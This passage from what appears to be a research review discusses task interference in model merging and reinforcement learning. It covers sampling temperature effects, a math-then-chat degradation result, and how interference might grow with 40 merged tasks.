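They also raised the sampling temperature while training the mathematics model, which makes its answers more varied. As the temperature rose, the mathematics model's own accuracy kept improving, but the merged model's mathematics accuracy peaked at about 0.65 and then fell. This fits the theory that more variation among answers allows more interference, although the experiment changed only one task's temperature.

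Interference also occurs in reinforcement learning when the tasks are more varied. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* reports that a model trained on mathematics and then on general chat performed well below a chat specialist. Mathematics, science, code and logic all reward careful reasoning towards an answer that a program can check, whereas chat often needs a different style. The lack of harm from sequential training on those four tasks may therefore depend as much on the tasks as on reinforcement learning.

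The main experiments in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* also used four tasks. In a merged model with 40 tasks, each task would be affected by 39 other updates instead of 3, and effects that are negligible for one update could add up.
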